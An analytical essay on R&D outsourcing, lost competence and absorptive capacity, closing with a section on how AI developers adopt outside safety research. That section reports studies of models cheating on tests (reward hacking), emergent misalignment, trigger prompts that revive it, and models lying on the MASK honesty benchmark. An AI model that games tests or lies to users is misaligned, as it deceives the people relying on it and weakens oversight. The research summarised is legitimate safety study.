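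In *Outsourcing and Industrial Decline* (1992), Richard Bettis, Stephen Bradley and Gary Hamel gave an early warning that firms could lose technical competence by outsourcing. In 1996 Henry Chesbrough and David Teece argued that a firm can safely buy innovations that stand alone but should keep control of those that require changes throughout a product. One of their examples was IBM, which bought the processor for its personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and gradually lost control of the design.

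This argument adds a delayed effect to complementarity. In-house skill makes outsourced work more valuable, but outsourcing gradually erodes that skill. Suppose outsourcing saves a firm €10 million a year, and its staff's skill fades by 15% a year, the rate at which Ceccagnoli and colleagues depreciated past research. If losing the skill completely would cost €20 million a year in mistakes, and a partial loss costs proportionately less, the annual cost of mistakes will be €3 million after one year, €9.6 million after four and €11.1 million after five. Outsourcing looks profitable for four years and then loses money. Lokshin and colleagues related contracted R&D to productivity in the following year, so their estimates could easily miss such a delayed loss.

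### What Fiat's engineers could no longer do

The most detailed case is the Italian car maker Fiat. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) is based on 77 interviews between 1997 and 2008 with managers and engineers at Fiat, its two research centres and 16 of its main suppliers. Fiat had once designed its cars almost entirely in-house. In the 1990s it had suppliers design complete systems, including dashboards, brakes, air conditioning, seat belts and airbags. At the peak, suppliers did the engineering for 85% of a car's value.

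Fiat wanted to spend less on R&D facilities and to use suppliers' knowledge of electronics. It planned to specialise in the architecture of the car, meaning how the parts fit together, and to leave the parts to others. This would work if cars were modular, so that engineers could design each part separately as long as it met an agreed interface.

Electronics made cars less modular. Engineers used to design the fuel supply, engine and exhaust one after another, and a supplier could develop the catalytic converter separately. Newer cars had oxygen sensors that monitored the exhaust and software that adjusted the fuel in response, so a change to one part could affect all the others. Standard interfaces ensure that parts fit together physically, but not that the whole car performs well.

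Fiat had about 3,200 people working on new cars, but many had only a vague idea of how to design the components they were supposed to combine. They gave suppliers incomplete specifications, then had to redesign parts and negotiate who would pay. A supplier's engineer told researchers that people who had never designed a complex component could not really control those who did. Fiat usually corrected the faults before a car went on sale, but the costs and delays made it hard for the new models to break even. A study of patents or new-product sales might have missed this harm.

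The Fiat case provides less support for the claim that suppliers gain bargaining power, because Becker and Zirpoli deliberately left it aside. Some of the extra cost came from Fiat's own mistakes. According to *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017), Fiat asked suppliers for components that performed better than its cars needed.

Fiat's research centres still employed engineers who understood the components in depth, and Becker and Zirpoli think these engineers could have guided the suppliers. The development teams lacked this knowledge, and much of it was too specific and too hard to write down for the centres to pass on. A firm can therefore employ experts on a technology and still buy it badly if those experts do not deal with the suppliers.

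Some of the knowledge Fiat lacked was also new. Car makers had little experience of electronics before the 1990s, and Fiat's engineers missed the chance to learn how to design electronic systems because suppliers did the work. The result for the firm is much the same as if its engineers had forgotten, but accounts of lost competence usually describe a skill that the firm once had.

### Recovery with little money

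Fiat increased outsourcing sharply from 1996 and found a lasting response to its loss of technical competence only in 2005, a year after nearly going bankrupt. It wanted to bring the work back in-house, but a manager recalled that it had "no money and no time". Instead, it hired some specialists, moved staff between its research centres and development teams, and reduced suppliers' share of engineering on new systems to about 50%.

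Fiat's main idea was for its engineers to practise on one model in each market segment, called the template, by designing all its key systems with suppliers' help. Suppliers could then do most of the work on later models in the segment by adapting the template's solutions. Having designed the systems once, Fiat's engineers could specify them in detail and check what suppliers delivered. Fiat also paid some suppliers specifically to teach its staff.

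Zirpoli and Becker report that the Fiat Bravo took 18 months to develop, eight fewer than the Stilo, and attribute the improvement partly to what the engineers had learnt. The comparison is weak evidence for this. The Stilo was the template for the Bravo, and a car based on an existing one should take less time to develop, whoever designs it. The Stilo also went on sale in 2001, four years before Fiat adopted the new system, so its engineers could not have learnt from that system while designing it. Computer simulation improved over the same period and helped cut the number of prototypes for a new car from 215 to 24 in ten years.

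Hindsight may also have shaped the managers' explanation of what went wrong. The most important interviews took place between 2006 and 2008, when Fiat had a new chief executive and a new strategy, and its managers had reason to blame the old strategy. However, the researchers had been interviewing people since 1997, and the suppliers' engineers described the same lack of knowledge.

Becker and Zirpoli chose Fiat because it had gone unusually far with outsourcing and then reversed course. Such a case can show how a firm loses competence and how long it takes to respond (nearly a decade at Fiat), but not how often outsourcing has this effect. Surveys are better suited to that question. Grimpe and Kaiser named the loss of practice as one danger of contracting out R&D, but hardly any firms in their sample contracted out enough to test this.

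### Boeing's 787

Boeing outsourced the design and manufacture of large sections of its 787 Dreamliner and delivered the first aircraft in 2011, more than three years late. Zirpoli and Becker say researchers usually attribute such failures to product complexity and the difficulty of coordinating many outside firms. They think this explanation overlooks the learning that engineers lose when they no longer do the design work, but their evidence comes from Fiat rather than Boeing.

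A supplier may deliver parts late because its contract gives it little reason to hurry, or because the schedule was never realistic, even if the buyer's engineers could have designed the parts themselves. Vague specifications, or faults that the buyer's engineers could not recognise or explain, would be better evidence of lost competence than late parts. Zirpoli and Becker also mention the Airbus A380, but its delays arose largely from a serious coordination failure within Airbus, where French and German engineers had designed the wiring with incompatible versions of the same software.

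The 787 is therefore better evidence that a design shared among many firms is hard to coordinate than that Boeing had lost technical competence. The two explanations are compatible, since engineers who understand a part are more likely to notice when its supplier is in trouble. Aircraft makers have disagreed about which work they can safely outsource. Airbus took the development and production of flight controls back in-house, while Boeing left them with suppliers, although both companies outsourced mainly to cut costs.

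### Patent lawyers and internet banking

Larger samples can show whether firms that outsource more do worse on average. Reitzig and Wagner (2010), in *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, used European Patent Office records on 504 of the most active European applicants between 1980 and 2001. Some had their own staff write and file their patent applications, while others paid outside law firms. On average, the firms outsourced 48% of applications.

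Anyone who drafts a patent application has to search for earlier inventions, and so learns what competitors are working on. A firm's own staff can combine this with their knowledge of its plans, while an outside lawyer may see the same documents without realising which competitor matters. Reitzig and Wagner therefore expected firms that outsourced their applications to become worse at spotting competitors' patents that they should challenge. They measured this by counting the oppositions firms filed, which are requests for the patent office to revoke a patent, made within nine months of its being granted.

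Across 373 firms and 6,154 yearly observations, moving from fully in-house to fully outsourced filing was associated with 27% fewer oppositions, after controlling for the number of applications and several other factors. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 35%. The average firm filed fewer than two oppositions a year, so this is a loss of about one opposition every two years. Reitzig and Wagner found no sign that the effect grew faster at high levels of outsourcing.

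Reitzig and Wagner also tested whether a firm loses less if it keeps some work of every kind. A firm that outsources half its patent applications could give outside lawyers everything in electronics and keep everything in chemistry, or it could divide each field equally. Their coefficients imply that the firm would file about 15% fewer oppositions under the first arrangement than if it outsourced nothing, and about 8% fewer under the second. They describe the benefit of keeping some work in every field as much smaller, about 7% of the loss from complete outsourcing. The estimate is only just significant at the 5% level, and not all of their further checks supported it.

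Lost knowledge may not fully explain these results. A firm that loses interest in patents might send its applications to outside lawyers and also stop challenging competitors. Reitzig and Wagner concede that they cannot rule out such selection. They describe their model as a fixed-effects model, but like Hagedoorn and Wang's, it also estimates the effect of a firm's nationality, so lasting differences between firms may still influence the result.

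Firms that outsourced more of their applications had a higher proportion granted, presumably because specialised lawyers wrote them better. Firms that used outside lawyers for oppositions also filed more oppositions. A manager who judged the law firms by their success with applications would have seen only benefits, because the harm occurred in a different activity.

Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, used a survey and archival records to study banks that adopted internet banking. She similarly found that banks that relied more on outsourcing performed worse afterwards, though the disadvantage was smaller for those with experience of related technology. A supplier can provide a working website, but the bank still has to connect it to its accounts, branches and other services.

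The result for experienced banks is consistent with in-house knowledge and purchased technology being complements. The overall disadvantage is harder to interpret, because banks with weak technical staff have more reason to outsource and might also have done badly with their own systems. It is also doubtful that this counts as hollowing out. Internet banking was new, so the banks that outsourced it did not lose an existing skill. They may have missed the chance to learn one, like Fiat's engineers with electronics.

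### Knowing more than one makes

Aircraft engine makers stopped producing some components without losing their understanding of them. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied engine control systems as they changed from hydromechanical to digital electronic. Engine makers bought many of the components from specialised suppliers but kept developing their own knowledge of how these worked, because they needed it to specify and test the components and fit them into the engine.

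Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons why a firm should know more than it needs to make its own products. The first is that technologies develop at different speeds. If electronic controls improve faster than fuel pumps, someone has to work out what the new controls require of the pump, and neither supplier may know enough about the other's product. The second is that parts can affect each other in ways nobody predicted, as when sensors and software linked the fuel supply to the exhaust in Fiat's cars.

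A firm can buy a component and still understand how it works. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, criticise other researchers for assuming that a firm that buys a component also chooses to stop understanding it. *Exploring the Miracle* (Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe, 2007) concludes from aeronautics patents that the firms that combine everyone's contributions need the broadest knowledge. But patents are better evidence of what these firms know than of what they need to know, since a large aircraft maker would probably have patents in many fields anyway.

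The engine makers' experience seems to contradict Becker and Zirpoli's conclusion from Fiat that firms do not always manage to know more than they make, but most of the difference comes from what the firms outsourced. The engine makers outsourced production but kept working on the underlying technology, so their engineers still got practice. Fiat's development teams outsourced the design work. Fiat's research centres knew more than the company made, but this knowledge helped little in daily dealings with suppliers.

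### What to keep

No firm can stay in practice at designing everything it buys. Fiat chose which components to design in-house based on how strongly each affected what customers valued in a car and how closely it depended on the rest of the vehicle.

| Effect on what customers value | Dependence on the rest of the car | Fiat's approach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Close | Design it in-house | Suspension |
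| Strong | Loose | Outsource with very detailed specifications | Brakes |
| Weak | Close | Design it jointly, with the supplier as specialist | Safety system |
| Weak | Loose | Outsource with broad specifications | Air conditioning |

The criteria are sensible but difficult to apply without the knowledge they are meant to protect. Fiat got into trouble because it thought its components were more independent than they were, and a firm that has already lost its expertise may repeat the mistake. The right classification also changes with technology, as it did when electronics connected the engine to the exhaust, so a firm has to know enough about the components it outsources to notice when one needs to be reclassified.

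Whether knowledge survives without practice seems to depend on what it is used for. Fiat's research centres preserved an understanding of how components work, but not the skill of guiding a supplier through a particular project. That skill apparently needs practice, though perhaps not on every project. Fiat's template models and the firms that kept some patent work in every field both suggest that a little practice in each important kind of work preserves more knowledge than a lot of practice in a few. Neither result is strong enough to show how much practice a firm needs.

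Toyota kept its technical competence by never depending on its suppliers for essential knowledge. It involves them closely in designing its cars, but it also develops some component technology, tools and equipment itself. Zirpoli and Becker point out that this takes a large in-house R&D budget. A firm that follows Toyota's example will therefore save less from outsourcing than it would expect from comparing its own costs with its suppliers' prices.

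## Evidence from changes in research costs and public science

When firms choose both how much research to do and how much to buy, good management could easily explain why the two rise together, even if neither makes the other more valuable. The same doubt applies to the evidence for absorptive capacity. Studies usually find that firms with more R&D gain more from their rivals' R&D, but *R&D/Returns Causality* raises the possibility that this reflects innate differences between firms. Changes that firms did not choose, such as new tax rates, shifts in government funding and lotteries for research vouchers, help to show whether such differences are the cause. For example, a tax credit for contracted research gives well-managed and badly managed firms alike a reason to buy more of it. If their own research then grows as well, good management is an unlikely explanation.

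Economists call two activities price complements if firms do more of one when the other becomes cheaper, and price substitutes if they do less. The exclusion test relies on this idea. Two activities are complementary in results if each makes the other more productive. This leads to price complementarity if a firm can spend as much as it likes, but a firm with a fixed research budget may have to cut its own research to buy more contracts.

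### Tax credits

In *Absorptive Capacity and R&D Tax Policy*, Watkins and Paff (2007) studied biopharmaceutical and software firms in California and Massachusetts. Tax credit rates for in-house R&D and for basic research bought from outside changed differently over time in the two states, so the relative cost of the two kinds of research varied between states and years. Watkins and Paff estimated how firms divided their budgets as this relative cost changed, and found that in-house R&D and purchased basic research were substitutes. The result held for small firms alone and for a sample with a wider range of sizes. This is surprising because Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that a firm's own research should help most when the outside knowledge is basic research.

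However, a change in how a firm divides its budget does not show that it wants less of either activity. Suppose a tax credit halves the cost of in-house R&D, and a firm responds by raising its in-house spending, measured before the credit, from $1 million to $4 million and its spending on contracts from $1 million to $2 million. Contracts fall from a half to a third of its spending, although the firm buys twice as many. These figures follow from a Cobb-Douglas function in which both exponents are one third and each activity raises the return to the other.

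Economists summarise such shifts with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. It equals one in this example. In a standard model with only two inputs, it can't be negative, so a positive elasticity is compatible with complementarity in results. To establish price substitution, researchers must show that the amount of contracted research falls when in-house research becomes cheaper, or the reverse.

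The tax costs are also hard to measure. In *State-Level R&D Tax Credits*, Paff compared the R&D spending of Californian biopharmaceutical and software firms in 1994–1996 and 1997–1999. She found some evidence that higher credits increased spending. But when she calculated each firm's tax price for in-house research, spending appeared to respond far more strongly than in earlier studies, where a 1% fall in price typically raised spending by about 1%. She lists measurement error among the possible reasons. Errors in these prices would also distort an estimate of how firms substitute between in-house and contracted research. Some of the variation in tax prices may also come from the firms themselves, since a company without taxable profits often cannot use a credit immediately.

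A Canadian reform in 2004 changed which small firms qualified for a more generous R&D tax credit. In *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*, Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2014) estimate that the reform raised total R&D by 17% among eligible firms, and that spending on contracted R&D responded more strongly than spending on researchers' wages. This does not show whether contracted and in-house R&D are complements, because the credit made both cheaper at the same time. Contracted R&D may have responded more because firms can sign a contract faster than they can hire staff. The response was also greater among firms that had already invested in R&D equipment and other research capital. These firms may have been better able to use additional research, or may have had more projects ready.

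Taxes on royalties make imported technology more expensive, so they provide a test of whether firms replace licences with their own research. Where these taxes were high, the foreign affiliates of multinational companies did more research locally, substituting it for imported technology. But much of that technology came from the affiliates' own parent companies, so the affiliates may have been replacing research done elsewhere in the group rather than outside knowledge.

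### How politics changes the supply of university science

University research offers a broader test because it reaches firms through publications, new PhD graduates, and university patents. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) estimated how the supply of each affected in-house research at 3,372 American listed companies from 1986 to 2015.

The study first measured how relevant university science was to each company. A company that had published mostly in chemistry counted as exposed to new chemistry papers, and one with many semiconductor patents counted as exposed to university patents in that technology. For doctorates, a language model compared dissertation abstracts with the abstracts of the company's patents.

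A breakthrough in gene editing, for example, would increase both university and corporate research, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for changes in federal funding that had political causes. Congressional subcommittees set the budgets of research agencies, which tended to be larger when the majority party held a smaller share of the seats and when Democrats held a larger share. They used these shares to predict the R&D budgets of 12 main agencies and a group of smaller ones, then traced the predicted money from agencies to scientific fields and from fields to companies. If politics increases the predicted budget for medical research, a drug company's exposure to university science rises by more than a chip maker's.

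The political composition of a subcommittee should not directly affect whether a company's research is going well. Federal agencies also buy research from companies, so Arora and colleagues controlled for each company's own grants and contracts.

### Publications, people and patents

Without the political instruments, companies exposed to more university science of any kind had slightly more patents. When the instruments were used, the effect of university patents became negative, the effect of doctorates became much larger, and publications had almost no effect. The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in university patents or doctorates affected four measures of corporate research. The reported effects are linear extrapolations from the slope at the average, while the recalculated effects use the logarithmic equation that Arora and colleagues estimated.

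| Corporate research | University patents, reported | University patents, recalculated | Doctorates, reported | Doctorates, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | −51% | −25% | +53% | +38% |
| Scientific publications | −33% | −17% | +22% | +15% |
| Prominent scientists employed | −8% | −4% | +9% | +5% |
| R&D spending | −38% | −19% | +33% | +22% |

The gap is large because an increase of one standard deviation would multiply the average stock of relevant university patents by 2.9, from 266 to 778. The estimated coefficient is −0.256, and 2.9 to the power of −0.256 is about 0.76, so corporate patents would fall by roughly a quarter rather than a half. The effect of university patents on R&D spending is significant only at the 10% level.

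The near-zero effect of publications on corporate patents is estimated fairly precisely. The coefficient is 0.021 with a standard error of 0.012, so even at the upper end of the 95% interval, doubling the number of relevant publications would raise corporate patents by only 3%. But the estimates relate corporate research to the stock of publications in the previous year, and a discovery may take much longer to become an invention. The measure also assigns no relevant publications to companies that had recently published nothing themselves, which make up at least half of the yearly observations, so it cannot show how those companies respond to science. Among companies that published at some point, the effect was also close to zero.

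The positive effect of doctorates is open to a different objection. The measure matches each corporate patent with up to 1,000 similar dissertations, so a company with more patents tends to be matched with more doctorates. Since companies that patent heavily in one period tend to do so in the next, this way of matching could by itself create a positive relationship. However, the effect remained positive with two other measures, which depend on the mix of a company's patents rather than their number.

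The standard errors may be too small throughout. Arora and colleagues allowed for correlation across years within the same company, but companies in similar fields also depend on the same agencies. With only 13 groups of agencies, the thousands of companies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### Which forms are complements

More doctorates led companies to do more of their own research, so doctorates and in-house research are price complements. This is close to what one would expect of any input, because when scientists become easier to hire, a laboratory costs less to run and a company will usually expand it. The result does not show that outside knowledge made the company's existing scientists more productive. Hiring makes outside knowledge part of in-house research as soon as the new employee starts work.

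University patents led companies to do less of their own research, so Arora and colleagues call these patents substitutes for in-house research. Companies might license university inventions instead of making their own, and the additional supply should then increase their value. Or start-ups might use the inventions to compete with them, which should reduce their value. The researchers' coefficient implies that doubling the number of relevant university patents reduced a company's market value relative to its assets by about 11%. They conclude that competition outweighed the benefit of having more inventions to buy.

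An increase in university patents makes external sourcing easier but also strengthens rivals. A company may cut its research because a start-up has taken some of its market, even if it never licenses anything from a university. The increase therefore fails the exclusion test, which requires the outside factor to affect in-house research only through external sourcing. This makes the result much less useful as evidence on how the two activities affect each other.

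Among companies at the technological frontier, defined as the tenth with the most patents combining technologies in new ways, university patents had almost no effect on corporate patents, and the effect of doctorates was larger than at other companies. This fits the idea that strong in-house research helps a company use outside science. However, the classification uses patents from the same year as the outcome, so a company that happened to patent a lot in one year was more likely to count as being at the frontier. This objection applies less to the effect on companies' own publications, where the reduction was also smaller at the frontier but did not disappear.

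Arora and colleagues also report that publications complement in-house research in the life sciences. In the working paper, the effect on life-science companies' own publications differs significantly from the effect in the reference industries, but the effect in those industries is slightly negative. The total effect for life sciences is about 0.006, so doubling the relevant publications would raise the companies' own output by less than half a per cent. The later version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2026), keeps the main findings on doctorates and university patents. It describes the average response to publications as small, with stronger complementarity in the life sciences and near the frontier.

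Public research looks more beneficial in studies that include younger companies. Pierre Azoulay and others, cited by Arora and colleagues, found that an extra $10 million in grants from the US National Institutes of Health led to 2.3 more patents by drug and biotechnology firms. More than half of the resulting patents concerned diseases other than those the grants were for. The estimate includes start-ups founded on university discoveries, so private patents may rise even if established companies do less research.

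### Who uses public science first

Many firms can read the same paper, so the advantage of using it may go to those that notice it early. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found that the average private return to using public science is small, particularly in crowded technical fields, but larger for the first firm to use it, partly because that firm can obtain broader patents. Firms that take part in scientific research are more likely to be first. This supports Cohen and Levinthal's argument and could help explain why publications have so little effect on the average company. However, the link between taking part in research and being first is an association. A firm at the centre of a new field might publish more and notice new papers sooner without one causing the other.

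The historical study *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) reports that large American firms near the technological frontier were especially likely to invest in research in disciplines where the country's universities lagged behind. These firms apparently used their laboratories as a substitute for public science that was lacking. They may still have needed their scientists to follow research done elsewhere, since others were ahead of American universities in these disciplines.

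### Voucher lotteries

Lotteries are the cleanest way to change how much outside knowledge firms buy. Some public schemes have used them to give small firms vouchers for outside help. Dutch vouchers paid for research, while Britain's Creative Credits paid for creative services such as design, which are only loosely related to research. Because chance decides who wins, comparing winners with losers can show whether vouchers lead to projects that firms would not otherwise have commissioned.

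A lottery of this kind cannot settle whether in-house skill makes outside help more valuable, because it randomly assigns vouchers but not skilled staff. If vouchers did more for firms with skilled staff, the reason might be the skill or something that usually accompanies it, such as better management. A better trial would randomly assign firms to receive a voucher, a subsidised engineer, both or neither. These are the four groups that the definition of complementarity compares.

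### Comparison with the surveys

These studies neither confirm nor refute the survey finding, suggested by the Belgian averages, that firms gain more from using in-house research and external knowledge together, because none of them varied the two activities separately and measured the results. The vouchers changed only external sourcing, and the American tax study measured how firms divided their budgets, not what they invented or earned.

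This evidence weakens the common inference from the surveys that more outside knowledge will lead firms to expand their own research. Firms expanded their research when they could hire more scientists, cut it when universities patented more, and hardly changed it when universities published more. An average over several forms of outside knowledge, such as the Belgian one, can hide these differences.

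The evidence and the surveys agree more closely about which firms benefit. Companies at the frontier gained more from the supply of scientists and lost less to university patents, much as the drug companies that published most gained more from licences. But politics changed only the supply of university science, and the companies had reached the frontier by themselves. It is still unknown whether a weaker company would respond the same way if it built up its own research.

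## What AI developers have adopted from outside safety research

Outside safety research reaches AI developers mostly by the cheapest route, published work, often with code or test questions attached. American companies hardly changed their own research when universities published more, so AI developers may also make little use of research they can read for free. There appears to be no systematic study that takes a list of published safety methods and records which developers tried each one and with what result. The available evidence is limited to individual methods that can be traced from the original paper into developers' own documents.

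Such documents can show that a developer adopted a method. They are much weaker evidence that the developer applied it well, and weaker still that the resulting model is safer.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the older procedure, developers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward while keeping the language model close to its starting version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper by researchers at Stanford, showed that developers can train on preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

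*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Let *r*(*y*) be the reward for answer *y*, and *π*₀(*y*) the probability that the starting model gives that answer. The model that best balances reward against staying close to the start is

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the start, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

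*r*(*y*) = *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*

In the standard model of preferences, the chance that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Z* is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the loss for one comparison is

−ln *σ*(*β* ln(*π*(*y*₁)/*π*₀(*y*₁)) − *β* ln(*π*(*y*₂)/*π*₀(*y*₂)))

where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*). The loss is 0.693 at the start of training. With *β* at 0.1, it falls to 0.626 once the preferred answer is twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely.

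Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO) for its Llama 3 models and described its changes to the method in a 2024 technical report. Its engineers excluded formatting tokens from the loss calculation. They also added a term that keeps the preferred answer likely, because the original loss can fall even while the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely. DeepSeek used DPO for an early chat model in 2024, and Alibaba used it for Qwen2.5. All three companies could work from the published paper, but they also needed preference data, which was the expensive part.

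The method spread largely because it was convenient. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported results similar to or better than those of existing methods, with almost no tuning. Whether the method improves safety depends on the training data, since the same loss can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to flatter its users. The paper also left open how well the training carries over to requests unlike those in the data. The method's wide adoption is therefore good evidence that developers read outside research, but it does little to show that they need a safety team to use it.

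### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to break these into parts that people can interpret. It approximates the activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is a fixed direction that ideally corresponds to one concept, and each *f* is how strongly that concept is present. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the *f*s, which keeps most of them at zero. Anthropic and researchers outside the large developers both published early results in 2023.

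Google DeepMind had to do a good deal of work before it could use sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, its interpretability team named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals and described the tools it had built for Google's own software. The team also improved the method. The penalty that limits the number of active concepts also distorts the estimates of how strongly the remaining ones are active. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this distortion by separating the choice of concepts from the estimate of their strength.

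The team then tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that add up weighted activations and need little compute. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority because of this and parallel work. Seven of the eight people who reported the result had also co-written the paper on the improved version, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the failure, and they had no obvious reason to want the autoencoders to do badly.

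Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider set of classification tasks. The two lead researchers did the work in a mentoring programme under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, so it was not fully independent of the first test. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method to compare against. A developer whose staff stopped at the first promising result would have adopted the method for the wrong reason. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

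Anthropic continued to use sparse autoencoders, and tried their features alongside other interpretability methods in the alignment assessment for its *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder may suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Google's test did not measure this, so the two companies' decisions are compatible. Neither developer has shown that the method made a released model safer.

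In Arora and Gambardella's terms, Google's team used its ability to evaluate and adopted less as a result. In a count of adopted methods, this would appear as a failure to use outside research.

### Inoculation prompting

Training data often teach a model something unwanted along with something useful. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour during training, the model is less likely to learn to produce it without being asked. Two groups published the idea under the same name in October 2025.

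*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) came from researchers at University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. In a more serious test, they trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced this effect.

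*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) has two Anthropic employees, a Redwood Research researcher and members of Anthropic's fellowship programme among its authors. The researchers trained a small model on programming answers that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model produced more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

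The method reached Anthropic through a joint project with its existing staff. Both papers trained models on fixed examples, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. In that setting, inviting the model to cheat may make it cheat more. Anthropic's staff adapted the method to reinforcement learning. In a November 2025 paper on reward hacking in the company's production training environments, they reported that describing cheating as acceptable during training stopped it from leading to wider misbehaviour, although the model still learnt to cheat. This is strong evidence that a developer seriously tried the method, but it does not establish how much the method has affected released models.

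Developers cannot simply copy a successful prompt. Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when they changed "behave" to "respond". They recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four cases, the strength of this effect correlated with later success at between 0.57 and 0.90, but the rule failed with a model that had not learnt to follow instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rephrasings of one prompt and kept the best.

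A well-chosen prompt may still only hide the problem. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could bring out malicious answers from an inoculated model, even though they had never used that prompt in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that, after common interventions, particular triggers can still bring out emergent misalignment. It cites a critique co-written by Maxime Riché, one of Tan's co-authors, which says that some apparent successes arise because a model learns to misbehave only under prompts like those used in training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both groups found that irrelevant instructions worked much less well. But a developer that tested an inoculated model only with its usual prompt could wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour had gone.

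### The MASK honesty test at xAI

xAI's adoption of the MASK benchmark is the best-documented case of a developer adopting an outside safety test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describes a way to measure whether models are honest rather than whether they are correct. The researchers ask a model a question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, ask it separately what it believes, and compare the two answers. The model lies if it holds a consistent belief and contradicts it. They publicly released 1,000 of the scenarios. One of the researchers, Dan Hendrycks, had become a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023, so the company may have learned of the test through him as well as through the paper.

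xAI's first draft of a risk policy, *RMF Draft* (2025), left blank the thresholds that its models would have to meet. The final version, *Risk Management Framework* (2025), allowed a model's release only if it lied in fewer than half of the scenarios in the MASK benchmark. *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers' own summary, reports that models lied between 20% and 60% of the time, so many existing models would have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a lying rate of 71.9%.

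| Source of the figure | Model | Version of the test | Rate of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 card | Grok 4 | Original | 43% |
| November 2025 card | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | Original | 46% |
| November 2025 card | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Original | 49% |
| April 2026 card | Grok 4.20 | Modified | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 card | Grok 4.5 | Regraded | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 card | Grok 4.6 | Regraded | 1.90% |

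xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training for honesty reduced lying, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more than Grok 4. Both can be true if Grok 4.1 would have lied even more without the training, but the card gives no figure for that. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the true rate for the reasoning version may have been above the 50% limit.

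The fall in the lie rate from 27% to 0.67% coincided with a change in grading. According to xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the new version does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is arguably reasonable, because a "lie" on this test may be plain obedience. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one kind of scenario that gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. But if the regrading alone caused the fall, about 97% of the earlier lies would have to be role-play. Publishing both gradings for the same model would show how much of the fall was real. The rate then nearly tripled in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, under what appears to be the same grading.

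xAI meanwhile dropped the threshold, which was still in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) in December. The Grok 4.5 card treats the result as an indicator rather than as something a model can pass or fail, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June, refers only to "a set of benchmarks". A developer can thus keep using an adopted test after its result can no longer block a release.

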